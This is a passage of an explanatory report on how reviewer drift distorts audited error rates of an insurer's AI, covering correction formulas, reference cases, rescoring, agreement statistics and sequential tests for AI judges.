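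Adding many errors without giving feedback might lead reviewers to pass doubtful decisions. When blue dots became more common in Levari and colleagues' experiment, students called fewer doubtful dots blue. False feedback is no better a solution. Caruso and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which exaggerating people's misses made them flag too much, and an insurer using this method would have to deceive its own staff.

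The added cases also need to resemble the AI's real mistakes. If they are all mistyped sums, reviewers may learn to look only for mistyped sums. The insurer should keep the mix of known cases the same from month to month, because changing it shifts the reviewers' criterion. If the insurer doubles the share of known errors in June, the reported error rate may rise that month for that reason alone.

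## How does drift distort the error rate that an audit reports?

Drift changes the reported error rate by changing the reviewers' sensitivity, their specificity, or both. When errors are rare, a slight increase in the share of correct decisions that reviewers flag can distort the reported rate more than a large increase in the share of errors they miss.

### The formula

Let *p* be the AI's true error rate. Wrong decisions make up a share *p* of the audit sample, and reviewers flag a share of them equal to their sensitivity. Correct decisions make up the other 1 − *p*, and reviewers flag a share of those equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two groups of flags gives

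reported rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equation for medical tests and solves it for the true rate. This is one way to correct the error rate that an audit reports.

Suppose the insurer's AI gets 4% of its decisions wrong every month, and the reviewers start with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The table shows the reported error rate at the start and after two kinds of drift.

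| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags on wrong decisions | Flags on correct decisions | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 98% | 3.20% | 1.92% | 5.12% |
| Specificity slips | 80% | 96% | 3.20% | 3.84% | 7.04% |
| Sensitivity falls instead | 60% | 98% | 2.40% | 1.92% | 4.32% |

If an AI errs in 4% of its decisions, and its reviewers have 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the audit reports an error rate of 5.12%. If specificity then falls by 2 points, the reported rate rises by more than a third, although the AI has not changed. If sensitivity instead falls by 20 points, the AI seems to have improved, because the reviewers miss twice as many of its errors. Drift can also hide a real change. If the AI's error rate rises to 5% while sensitivity falls to 60%, the reported rate falls to 4.9%.

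Subtracting the true rate from the reported one gives the bias:

bias = (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) − (1 − sensitivity) × *p*

At the start this is 1.92 − 0.80 = 1.12 percentage points. False flags and missed errors would cancel if specificity were about 99.2%, but the insurer can't tell from the verdicts whether they do. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive the equivalent expression for people who check a language model's answers. They point out that one fallible verdict per case is generally not enough to determine the true rate. An auditor also needs repeated reviews, expert rulings or further assumptions.

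### Why specificity matters most when errors are rare

Out of 10,000 decisions, 400 are wrong and 9,600 are correct. Each percentage point of specificity that the reviewers lose adds 96 false flags, while each point of sensitivity they lose removes only 4 justified ones. A loss of specificity therefore changes the reported error rate 24 times as much as an equal loss of sensitivity. The effects would be equal in size only if half of the AI's decisions were wrong.

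The reviewers' overall accuracy barely reflects this. It falls only from 97.3% to 95.4% when specificity slips, but by then more than half of their flags are false and the reported rate is 76% above the true one. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) similarly warns that labelling errors can bias a later analysis even when more than 90% of the labels are right.

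Edwards and colleagues give the example of a health survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate study, the rapid test had a specificity of 96.9%, so about 3% of uninfected people would test positive. Correcting for false positives and missed infections lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. That figure is still very uncertain, because the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

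The reported rate can differ greatly between reviewers who see the same material. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up doctors' consultations, cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians' sensitivity could have been about 25%, if the automated reviewer was always right and the clinicians raised no false alarms, or the automated reviewer's specificity could have been about 81%, if the clinicians were always right and the automated reviewer missed nothing. An organisation that switched from the clinicians to the automated reviewer would see its reported error rate roughly quadruple.

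### Why a larger sample makes the false rise more convincing

Suppose specificity slips from 98% to 96% between May and June. A standard way to test whether chance could explain the rise from 5.12% to 7.04% is to divide it by its standard error:

*z* = (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / √(2*r̄*(1 − *r̄*)/*n*)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two reported rates, *r̄* is their average and *n* is the number of cases reviewed each month. By convention, a *z* above 1.96 is statistically significant.

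With 500 cases a month, the reviewers would typically flag about 26 decisions in May and 35 in June. That gives a *z* of about 1.3, so managers would probably treat the rise as noise. With 10,000 cases a month, *z* is about 5.7, and chance would produce such a difference less than once in ten million times. The test detects a real change, but it can't distinguish a change in the AI from a change in the reviewers. An insurer with the larger audit is therefore more likely to look for a fault in the AI that doesn't exist.

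A large sample can mislead even before any drift. With 500 cases, the range around May's 5.12% runs from about 3.2% to 7.1%, which includes the true rate of 4%. With 10,000 cases, the range narrows to between 4.7% and 5.6% and no longer includes the true rate. Combining bias and sampling error (as the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a typical total error of 1.5 points for the smaller sample and 1.1 for the larger one, so reviewing twenty times as many cases removes only about a quarter of the error.

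The US food-assistance programme SNAP shows how this can happen on a national scale. State caseworkers, not an AI, make the decisions, and the error rate is the share of benefit money paid wrongly, so the formula above doesn't apply exactly, but the audit is similar. Each month, states draw a random sample of households (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). State auditors then re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and work out the correct benefit.

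A 2015 report by the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General found that consultants had trained state reviewers to look for ways to clear cases in which they had found an error. For example, a reviewer might ask for extra pay slips in the hope of bringing a household's average income closer to the caseworker's figure. Cases that looked right at first did not get this extra scrutiny. Clearing real errors lowers sensitivity in the formula, while clearing false flags raises specificity. Either change reduces the reported error rate.

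In seven states that hired consultants, the reported error rate fell by an average of 55% from the year before they were hired to the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. The federal agency that runs SNAP objected that the Inspector General had not documented other possible causes. The Inspector General accepted that other factors might have contributed, but attributed the falls mainly to the consultants. Records from two of the states also showed how much individual practices changed the rate. In one, a review committee re-examined 53 cases with errors and cleared or reduced the errors in 16, which lowered the state's rate from 3.45% to 2.91%.

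USDA could not validate the data from 42 of 53 state agencies, according to its *SNAP Payment Error Rates*, so it published no national payment error rate for 2015. It published none for 2016 either. After USDA retrained staff and tightened its controls, the rate rose from 3.66% for 2014 to 6.3% for 2017. USDA (2018) attributed the rise largely to better measurement, not to more payment errors.

States together review about 50,000 cases a year. If the national rate were a simple share of those cases, its margin of error would be about 0.2 points, far less than its 2.6-point rise. The consultants' training was a deliberate intervention, so gradual drift might not move a rate as far, but a large sample wouldn't protect against drift any better.

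### How a pass threshold magnifies small changes

A threshold turns a gradual change in the reported rate into a yes-or-no outcome. The NAIC's benchmark for claims handling, for example, is 7%. With 500 cases a month, the insurer has about a 3% chance of exceeding it in May, when the expected reported rate is 5.12%, and a nearly 50% chance in June, when specificity has slipped and the expected reported rate is 7.04%. The AI's true error rate is 4% in both months.

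From October 2027, Chohlas-Wood writes, a state with a SNAP error rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its residents' SNAP benefits. A state that issues $2 billion of benefits a year would owe nothing at 5.9% and at least $100 million at 6%. The national rate rose from below 6% in 2014 to above 6% in 2017, mostly because of how reviewers measured the errors.

A threshold may also cause drift, because it gives the audited organisation a reason to prefer lenient reviewers. States with low error rates could earn federal bonuses, and four of the seven states that hired consultants received more than $15 million soon afterwards. One state's programme director told the Inspector General that competition for this money had made bias inevitable. An insurer whose own staff review its AI has a similar conflict of interest when the reported error rate approaches a limit.

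### Weights in risk-based samples

Auditors often review a larger share of high-risk decisions, since they expect to find more errors there. To estimate the overall rate, they weight each group by its share of all decisions:

overall rate = Σ *w*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

where *w*ⱼ is group *j*'s share of all decisions and *r*ⱼ is the rate that reviewers report for it.

Suppose 2,000 of the insurer's 20,000 monthly decisions are high-risk and 22% of them are wrong, while 2% of the other 18,000 are wrong. The overall error rate is again 4%. The insurer reviews 250 cases from each group. Each reviewed high-risk case represents 8 decisions and each reviewed ordinary case represents 72, so a false flag on an ordinary case adds nine times as much to the estimate as one on a high-risk case.

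If the reviewers' specificity is 98% in both groups, the weighted estimate is 5.12%, the same as for a simple random sample. If specificity falls to 96% for high-risk cases only, reviewers raise about four more false flags and the estimate rises to 5.3%. If it falls to 96% for ordinary cases only, they raise about five more and the estimate rises to 6.9%. The number of flags would hardly distinguish the two situations.

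Large weights also magnify chance errors. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of a language model's exam-style answers, grouped by how confident the model was. With 200 reviewed answers, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points when every group got the same number of reviews, and 2.46 when larger groups got proportionally more. The simulated reviewers never made mistakes, so real audits would have the reviewers' bias as well as this error.

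Risk-based sampling also makes errors more common among the cases reviewed, here 12% instead of 4%. This may shift the reviewers' criterion, and the weights can't correct for such a shift.

### False findings about groups

*From Alarms to Probabilities* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which reviewers' errors seem to have produced a false finding about groups. A factory's software checked refrigerator compressors for faults by their vibrations and graded its alarms as high, medium or low risk. A trained reviewer listened to the recordings for 1,161 compressors. These included all 461 with high-risk alarms but only 200 of the 2,707 with low-risk alarms, so each low-risk compressor reviewed represented about 13.5 compressors with low-risk alarms.

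The reviewer found problems in 25.2% of the high-risk group, 13.8% of the medium-risk group and 26.1% of the low-risk group, which suggested the grading was useless. Feng and colleagues then gave the reviewer a blind test with difficult recordings, half of them from compressors with planted faults. Excluding recordings the reviewer couldn't decide on, the reviewer flagged 19 of 21 faulty compressors, but also 11 of 19 sound ones. After they corrected for these errors, the high-risk group had the most faults and the low-risk group the fewest. This order held in 95% of repeated random draws from their data, or 83% when they redrew whole production campaigns.

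The blind test implies a specificity of 42%, meaning that the reviewer wrongly flagged 58% of sound compressors. That can't be true of every group, because the reviewer flagged only 13.3% of the compressors that had caused no alarm. Specificity in that group must have been at least about 87%. The corrected order therefore depends on the false-flag rate the researchers set for each group. They put the true share of faulty compressors in the no-alarm group at 4–10%. The group had more than 41,000 compressors, so each percentage point represents over 400.

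A reviewer's specificity thus depends on the cases as well as the person. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise attributes errors in human labels to the case, the person and the working conditions. If a storm brings the insurer more claims that are hard to judge, specificity may fall even though no reviewer's standard has changed. Edwards and colleagues advise measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each group if these rates may differ between groups, but this isn't always possible. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, for example, the sample used to check how accurately an AI judge compared review comments contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the paper had to assume that the judge was equally accurate on such pairs.

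Drift from month to month can create a false difference between groups, as drift within a session can when theft and roof claims are reviewed in separate halves. Suppose the insurer reviews claims from its northern region in May and from its southern region in June, and the AI's error rate is 4% in both regions. If specificity falls from 98% to 96% between the two months, the audit reports 5.12% for the north and 7.04% for the south. With thousands of cases, the insurer could be very confident of a regional difference that doesn't exist. If it reviewed half of each region's cases in each month, both regions would show about 6.1%, and the rise from May to June would appear in both.

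False flags can also make real differences look smaller. If the AI is wrong in 2% of northern and 6% of southern decisions, its error rate is three times as high in the south. At a specificity of 98%, the audit reports 3.6% and 6.7%, a ratio of 1.9. At 96%, the ratio is about 1.6. An insurer checking whether its AI treats two groups of customers equally could therefore see the gap narrow because its reviewers have become harsher.

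### Why adding machine labels does not remove the drift

An insurer could have an AI judge assess all 20,000 decisions and use a small human sample to correct the judge's mistakes. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method for doing this. In the simple version in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the estimate is

estimated rate = *J* − (*J*ₛ − *R*ₛ)

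where *J* is the share of all decisions that the judge flags, and *J*ₛ and *R*ₛ are the shares of the human-reviewed sample that the judge and the reviewers flag.

PPI gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average, if the human verdicts are correct. This holds however biased the machine's labels are, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which applied an extended version of the method to a live product test, adds that each further case the LLM judge assesses reduces the variance without adding bias.

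Suppose the judge flags 6% of all decisions and 6% of the human-reviewed sample in both May and June. In May the reviewers flag 5.12% of the sample, so PPI subtracts 0.88 points from the judge's 6% and gives 5.12%. In June the reviewers flag 7.04%, so PPI adds 1.04 points and gives 7.04%. The judge and the AI haven't changed, but the estimate rises by exactly as much as the reviewers' rate.

The machine labels can also make the false rise look more reliable. If the judge and the reviewers disagree on 2% of cases in May, PPI reduces the margin of error for a sample of 500 from 1.9 percentage points to about 1.3. If the reviewers' new false flags in June all fall on decisions that the judge passes, the *z*-score for the rise increases from about 1.3 to 1.7.

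*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) tested a related method in simulations. A machine labelled 50,000 items and two people labelled a random tenth of them. Methods that ignored the people's errors underestimated by 41–85% how strongly the true label depended on another characteristic of the items, and none of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 1,000 runs. Combining the two people's labels by majority vote didn't help, because both tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items.

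Estimates of the overall rate were within 1 percentage point of the true rate on average, but their 95% intervals contained the true rate in only 43–82% of runs, depending on label quality. About 43% of the simulated items belonged to the category of interest, so missed items and false flags could largely offset each other. In an audit where only 4% of decisions are wrong, there are too few missed errors to offset many false flags.

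Drift also distorts how accurate an organisation's AI judge appears to be. Choi and colleagues point out that if people's verdicts stand in for the truth, the judge's measured accuracy is its agreement with those people. In the insurer's example, the judge passes about 11% of the decisions that reviewers flag in May and 35% of those they flag in June, so it seems to be missing more errors. If the insurer responded by making the judge stricter, it would add the reviewers' false flags to the judge's verdicts.

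## How can an audit tell a change in the reviewers from a change in the AI?

If the insurer's reported error rate is higher in June than in May, the decisions could have changed, or the way reviewers judge them could have. To find out which, the insurer has to hold one of them constant. It can have reviewers judge the same decisions at two different times, or judge decisions from both months at the same time. It can also look at records that reviewers don't influence, such as support tickets.

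### Fixed reference cases

In the insurer's audit, a fixed reference case would be a claim file with the AI's decision on it. The insurer would put the same file in the review queue in several different months and make it look like any other case. Later changes to the AI or the case mix can't affect the file, so if reviewers come to flag such cases more often than chance would explain, the reviewers have changed. This works even if they have all changed together.

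Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT*, used the method during the live marking of an American exam in English literature. Normally only one marker scores each essay in that exam, which leaves few scores of the same essay to compare. Before the marking began, a panel of very experienced markers chose benchmark essays and agreed on a score for each. The markers scored copies of these essays during the marking, and the researchers recorded when each marker started and finished each packet of essays. Because the markers had the benchmark essays in common, the researchers could compare them and look for changes in their severity and accuracy over time.

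An audit can detect a change in the reviewers when they give a different verdict on the same case, even if the right answer is unknown. Cases with known answers also let the audit measure changes in sensitivity (the share of wrong decisions that reviewers flag) and specificity (the share of correct decisions that they accept).

The main obstacle is the number of cases. To detect a change in the share of flags from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each period needs about

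*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

cases, where *p̄* is the average of the two shares. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the change with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If false flags rise from 2% to 4% of correct decisions, the insurer needs about 1,140 known-correct cases in each period, nearly three times its monthly audit sample of 400. A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% takes only about 80 known-wrong cases to detect, although it distorts the reported rate much less.

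The figure of 1,140 applies if reviewers wrongly flag different cases each time. If a reviewer who wrongly flags a case in May always flags it again in June, the insurer can compare the two verdicts on each case, and about 400 cases may be enough.

Using doubtful cases can also reduce the number needed to detect a shift in the reviewers' criterion. Reviewers will keep passing an obviously correct decision even if their criterion moves a little, so most known-correct cases don't help detect the shift. If reviewers flag a set of doubtful decisions half the time, the signal detection model predicts that the shift that doubles false flags from 2% to 4% would raise the share of flags on these cases to about 62%. This assumes that the evidence in them varies as much as in ordinary correct decisions. About 270 cases per period would then be enough. But the insurer can't work out from the 12-point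 rise how far its error rate has moved, because that depends on how many doubtful decisions the ordinary sample contains. Doubtful cases also have no agreed answer, so they can't be used to measure sensitivity or specificity. An insurer could use them as an early warning and keep clear cases for those measurements.

### Recognised cases and outdated answers

Reviewers may recognise a case they have judged before, especially if it was memorable. A reviewer who repeats the old verdict from memory looks consistent even if their standard has changed. A reviewer who suspects a test may take more care than usual, which makes the verdict a poor measure of how they normally judge.

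Typical claims are therefore better than striking ones. The insurer can avoid repetition by collecting a large pool of old decisions, dividing it at random, and using a new part each month. The parts differ only by chance, so a steady rise in flags still suggests that the reviewers have changed. This design needs a larger pool and doesn't allow case-by-case comparison. In either design, reviewers should get no feedback on these cases, because they would learn the answers.

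Answers can also go out of date. If the insurer decides in July that a plumber's invoice is sufficient proof of water damage, a refusal that was correct in March is now wrong. A reviewer who flags it is following the rules, but an audit that still uses the March answer would count the flag as a false alarm. The reviewer's verdict changed because the rule did, so it would be a mistake to call the change drift. The insurer can retire the affected cases or have experts decide them again under the new rule. Introducing the replacements a month or two before the old cases leave would give it verdicts on both sets from the same period. Without that overlap, a difference between the sets could look like a change in the reviewers.

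A set of reference cases can also become unrepresentative. If it contains no claims for solar panels, it can't show that reviewers have become harsher on them.

### Hidden repeats

A hidden repeat is a case from a reviewer's ordinary work that the same reviewer later judges again without being told. Because it compares two verdicts by one person, changes in staff or in how work is divided can't affect the result. If the reviewer is merely inconsistent, passes should turn into flags about as often as flags turn into passes. If one kind of change is clearly more common, that suggests the reviewer's criterion has moved, provided that the insurer chose the repeats at random.

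In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the 2026 study of annoying passages, each person labelled 80 hidden repeats, 40 in each of two batches. These were passages from early in the person's sequence that reappeared later with new identifiers. One person gave the same label again 61 times and the other 67 times. Many of the changes had nothing to do with annoyance, because people could also answer "unsure". The first person changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying", which gives no sign of drift.

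Both verdicts on a repeated passage came from the same batch, so no number of such repeats could have revealed the second person's jump between batches. The first person's rate was about 11.5% in both batches but rose to 17.9% for the same kind of passage in a set labelled afterwards, which may be a sign of growing sensitivity, according to the paper. Repeats within a session can show fatigue or practice, but the insurer has to repeat cases months later to detect changes over that time.

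An audit that has reviewers judge the same cases twice would need far more than 80 repeats. Suppose the AI's error rate is 4%, and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors and wrongly flags 2% of its correct decisions. If the reviewer's mistakes on the two occasions are independent, about 5% of verdicts will change. Eighty repeats would produce about four changes, too few to show whether the reviewer has become stricter or more lenient.

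### Judging old decisions again

The insurer's current reviewers can also judge a random sample of decisions from an earlier month. Suppose reviewers flagged 5% of decisions in March and 9% in June, and the insurer had mixed 400 March decisions into the June queue with that month's 400. If the reviewers flag about 9% of both groups, the reviewers have changed since March. If they flag 5% of the March decisions and 9% of the June ones, the AI or the case mix has changed.

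This comparison works even if all the reviewers have drifted together or the whole team is new, because the same people judge decisions from both months at the same time. It doesn't show whether individual reviewers changed their judgements or the team's membership changed. With 400 decisions from each month, the difference has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the method can explain a jump of 4 points but not one of 1 point. The insurer also has to restore each file to its state on the day of the original review, so that reviewers don't see information the March reviewer didn't have, such as a later complaint from the customer.

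### The rescoring trap

A random sample of 100 old decisions would include only about five that reviewers had flagged, so an insurer that wants to learn more about flags might instead choose 50 flagged and 50 passed decisions. Comparing the new verdicts with the old ones is then badly misleading.

If the AI gets 4% of decisions wrong, and reviewers flag 80% of the wrong ones (sensitivity) and pass 98% of the correct ones (specificity), they flag 5.12% of all decisions. Wrong decisions make up 3.20 points of that, so 62.5% of the flags are right. The 50 flagged decisions therefore include about 31 wrong ones and 19 correct ones. A second reviewer who is equally strict but makes independent mistakes flags 80% of the 31 and 2% of the 19, or about 25 in total. Fewer than 1% of passed decisions are wrong, and the second reviewer flags about one of the 50 passed decisions.

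The first review flagged 50 of the 100 cases and the second flags about 27, even though no reviewer's standard has changed. Many of the 50 were flagged only because the first reviewer made a mistake, and the second reviewer seldom makes the same one. The drop could easily be mistaken for reviewers becoming much more lenient, especially as it would be highly significant in a standard paired test (*z* of about 4.6). Even if reviewers had become harsher, with specificity falling to 96%, the second review would flag only about 28.

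In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) studied this problem in exam marking, where boards rescore old answers to check that standards haven't changed. They simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions, a thousand times each. The usual comparison of old and new marks gave far too many false alarms when they chose equal numbers of answers from each score, but it was reliable when the selection had the same mix of scores as the original marking. With the insurer's numbers, a proportional selection of 100 cases would have about five flags in each review.

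An audit can have good reasons to use a different mix. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress, for example, chooses half of its answers in equal numbers from each score and half in proportion to how common each score is, partly to have enough examples of rare scores to identify markers' errors.

Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy requires a second, independent verdict on some cases in the first period. The insurer then separates the cases that the first reviewer flagged from those they passed. Within each group, it compares the second verdicts from March with the new verdicts from June. The table shows the expected results with the same error rates as before.

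| Second verdict given | Flags among cases first flagged | Flags among cases first passed |
|---|---|---|
| In March | 50.8% | 2.7% |
| In June, no drift | 50.8% | 2.7% |
| In June, specificity down to 96% | 51.5% | 4.6% |
| In June, sensitivity down to 60% | 38.3% | 2.5% |

The share of flagged cases in the selection no longer matters, because the insurer never compares a first verdict with a second one. The two columns also help to identify the kind of drift, because a loss of specificity appears mainly among the cases first passed and a loss of sensitivity mainly among those first flagged.

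In the simulations, this method raised false alarms about 2% of the time, no matter how the researchers had chosen the cases. It had good power to detect real drift, although less with only 50 cases. Power would be a bigger problem for the insurer, because false flags are so rare. To detect the rise from 2.7% to 4.6%, the insurer would need second verdicts on about 1,400 passed cases from March and another 1,400 from June. An insurer that did no double review in March can't use the method for March's cases.

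### Double review and the limits of agreement

In double review, two reviewers independently judge the same decisions in the same month, so any systematic difference between their flag rates comes from the reviewers. If both flag 5% in May, but in June one flags 8% and the other 5%, at least one of them has changed. The reviewer still at 5% may have become more lenient while the AI became worse. A third reviewer helps, because whoever has moved away from both colleagues is more likely to have drifted.

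The comparison is worth making separately for each question in the rubric. Zhang and Esposito found that their reviewers differed in severity mainly on questions of degree, such as how long a pause in an interview is too long. The reviewers hardly differed on questions about whether something had happened, such as whether the video froze. A reviewer could also be stricter than a colleague on one kind of question and more lenient on another, which an overall comparison would hide.

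Organisations often summarise double reviews with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement, *A*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *A*ₑ:

*κ* = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

Neither kappa nor the plain percentage of agreement can show whether reviewers have drifted in the same direction. The table starts with the same reviewers and AI as before, then changes one thing at a time.

| | Reported rate | Agreement | Kappa |
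|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.1% | 95.0% | 0.48 |
| The AI's error rate falls to 2% | 3.6% | 95.5% | 0.35 |
| Each reviewer's false flags double, independently | 7.0% | 91.3% | 0.34 |
| Both start flagging the same extra 2% of correct decisions | 7.0% | 95.0% | 0.61 |

The last row shows shared drift. Both reviewers might have decided, perhaps after talking about it, that a refusal letter without a telephone number is an error. They used to agree on passing such letters and now agree on flagging them, so agreement stays the same. Kappa rises, which a manager could take as a sign of better reviewing, even though the reported error rate became much less accurate that month. Conversely, kappa falls when the AI improves, even if the reviewers haven't changed.

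When one verdict is rare, agreement statistics can give opposite impressions of the same data. The two people in the annotation study labelled 91 and 66 of 989 passages as annoying, but only 19 passages got that label from both. They agreed on 88% of all passages, mostly because both found most passages acceptable. Two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on 85%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.18. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by rare categories, puts chance agreement at about 15% and is 0.86. For an audit, it is more useful to know that each person agreed with fewer than a third of the other's "annoying" labels.

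### Drift indices

Exam researchers have developed statistical indices that pick out individual markers whose judgements change. The indices come from Rasch models, which estimate the difficulty of the task, the quality of the work and the severity of the marker on a common scale. For yes-or-no verdicts, a simple version is

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *δ*ᵢ + *γ*ᵣₜ

*P* is the probability that reviewer *r* flags decision *i* in period *t*, *δ*ᵢ is how faulty the decision looks to reviewers in general, and *γ*ᵣₜ is the reviewer's severity in that period. An index of drift is the change in a reviewer's severity divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 or below about −2 warrant closer examination.

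In 2001, Wolfe and colleagues tested such indices on simulated marks, where they knew which markers had drifted. The indices worked well for markers who became steadily harsher or milder, and for those who came to use the middle or the ends of the scale more, if the changes were at least moderate. Practice and fatigue, which make a marker more or less accurate, were detected more than half the time only when their effect was very large. False alarms were close to the expected rate throughout.

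Growing severity is probably easier to detect than fatigue because it pushes all of a marker's scores in the same direction, which changes their average. Fatigue scatters scores both ways and leaves the average much the same. An insurer that tracks averages could therefore find a reviewer who has become harsher but overlook one who has stopped reading carefully. Cases where the AI's decision is known to be wrong would be a better way to find the careless reviewer.

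Myford and Wolfe's indices cover reviewers' accuracy and their use of the rating scale. Accuracy matters in any audit, but a yes-or-no verdict has no middle category for reviewers to overuse. An audit that grades the seriousness of errors could use both kinds of index.

The insurer can calculate something similar without a model if it assigns cases to reviewers at random. It subtracts the change in the colleagues' flag rate from the change in one reviewer's rate, which removes the effect of any change in the AI. Suppose one reviewer's flag rate rises from 5% to 8% between two quarters while the colleagues' rate stays at 5%, and the reviewer and the colleagues each judge 600 cases per quarter. The difference of 3 points has a *z* of only about 1.6, so the insurer couldn't rule out chance.

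Both the models and this simple calculation compare reviewers with each other, so drift that all reviewers share looks like a change in the AI. Fixed reference cases solve this because their *δ*ᵢ stays the same between periods. Full Rasch models can also correct the audit's results. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes a model in which severity can vary within a period, depending on the quality of the previous case.

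### Control charts and repeated checks

A control chart plots a measure month by month, with limits that it should rarely cross by chance. For a share, the limits are usually

*p̄* ± 3√(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) / *n*)

where *p̄* is the long-run share. A chart of the reported error rate can tell the insurer that something has changed, but not whether it was the AI or the reviewers. A chart of flags on reference cases can.

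Suppose reviewers judge 200 known-correct reference cases a month and normally flag 2%. The upper limit is 5%, or 10 flags, which they would reach by chance in fewer than 1% of months. If false flags double to 4%, they have only about a 28% chance of reaching it in any one month, so the alarm takes three or four months on average. A cumulative sum chart uses the evidence from earlier months as well:

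*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of flags this month and *k* is the number tolerated per month, for example 6. With 4 flags a month, the sum keeps returning to zero. With 8, it grows by about 2 a month until it crosses a limit. The insurer should calculate the normal level once and keep it. If it recalculates the level every month from recent data, slow drift will become part of the normal level and never trigger an alarm.

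The more often an organisation checks for drift, the more false alarms it gets. A test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in twelve independent monthly checks. The risk can be higher with an AI judge, because it can assess cases all day and a team may look at the results after every one.

### A continuous test for AI judges

AI judges need the same checks as human reviewers. A vendor can replace the model behind an AI judge without notice. Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each version as a different reviewer. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) developed a test that separates a change in the judge from a change in the AI it assesses. The test stays valid however often a team looks at the results.

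The test uses fixed reference cases that people scored before monitoring began. Their scores never change. At regular intervals, the current judge scores one of these cases again, and the test records the gap between its score and the human one. The gap feeds an imaginary bet that the judge has changed. The bet starts with a stake of 1, and each reference case multiplies it by

*e*ᵢ = 1 + *λ*ᵢ(*g*₀ − *g*ᵢ)

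Here *g*ᵢ is the gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *g*₀ is its average before monitoring. The size of the bet, *λ*ᵢ, depends only on earlier cases. This is a bet that the judge has become harsher, and a second bet is that the judge has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. Li's judge scored answers on five criteria, and two bets on each make ten, so setting the alarm at 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%.

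A second monitor tracks the scores on new output. If only that monitor raises an alarm, the test attributes the change to the AI. If the monitor on the reference cases also raises an alarm, either before the second monitor does or within a set number of items afterwards, the test attributes the change to the judge.

Li tried this on about 1,500 chatbot answers and about 1,500 summaries, changing the judge or the quality of the output partway through a stream of 1,200 items. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores after every observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged chatbot streams and 67% of the unchanged summary streams. Li's test did so in 3% of each. A carefully tuned cumulative-sum detector also raised few false alarms, but on the chatbot answers it detected only 8% of switches to a slightly more lenient model.

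Li's test detected that switch in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries when it used 200 reference cases and one was scored after every fifth item. Detection took a median of about 500 items or more. With 50 reference cases and one scored after every twentieth item, the test detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each collection.

Too few reference cases can also lead the test to attribute a change to the wrong source. In another experiment, Li made the judge much harsher. With the smaller set, the monitor of new output raised an alarm long before the reference cases triggered one, and the test wrongly attributed the change to the AI in 48 of 60 runs with chatbot answers. It never made this error with the larger set. A stricter prompt for the judge, a more realistic change, was harder to attribute. With a waiting period of 300 items, the test correctly attributed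 the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with chatbot answers and in every run with summaries. Half of these runs also included a real decline in the output. In such cases the test reports only the change in the judge, so a team has to check the AI again after dealing with the judge.

The reference cases can't reveal a change in the judge that affects only topics they don't cover. Even when they do cover a topic, Li's test is less likely to detect a change confined to that topic. Human answers also go out of date, whether the judge is an AI or a person, and Li recommends refreshing them periodically.

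An insurer could apply the same betting method to human verdicts and check them every week without accumulating false alarms. It would probably take longer to detect a change than Li did, because Li's judge gave graded scores on several criteria, which contain more information than a reviewer's "right" or "wrong". Li's judge also started afresh each time, so it could score the same 200 cases repeatedly, whereas a human reviewer might remember them. The changes Li tested were sudden, so the experiments don't show how quickly the test would detect a reviewer whose standard shifts a little each month.

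## How can results be compared when reviewers join, leave or are replaced?

When reviewers join or leave, the reported error rate can change even if the AI and every reviewer's standard stay the same. An insurer can measure and remove this effect if its old and new reviewers have judged cases from the same batch. If they haven't, it can't tell whether the error rate changed because the new reviewers are stricter or more lenient, or because the AI changed.

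### The roster term

Each reviewer's severity affects an average audit score in proportion to their share of the cases, so subtracting one period's average from the next gives

change in average score = (*θ*₂ − *θ*₁) + Σ (*s*ᵣ₂ − *s*ᵣ₁)*γ*ᵣ + change in average noise

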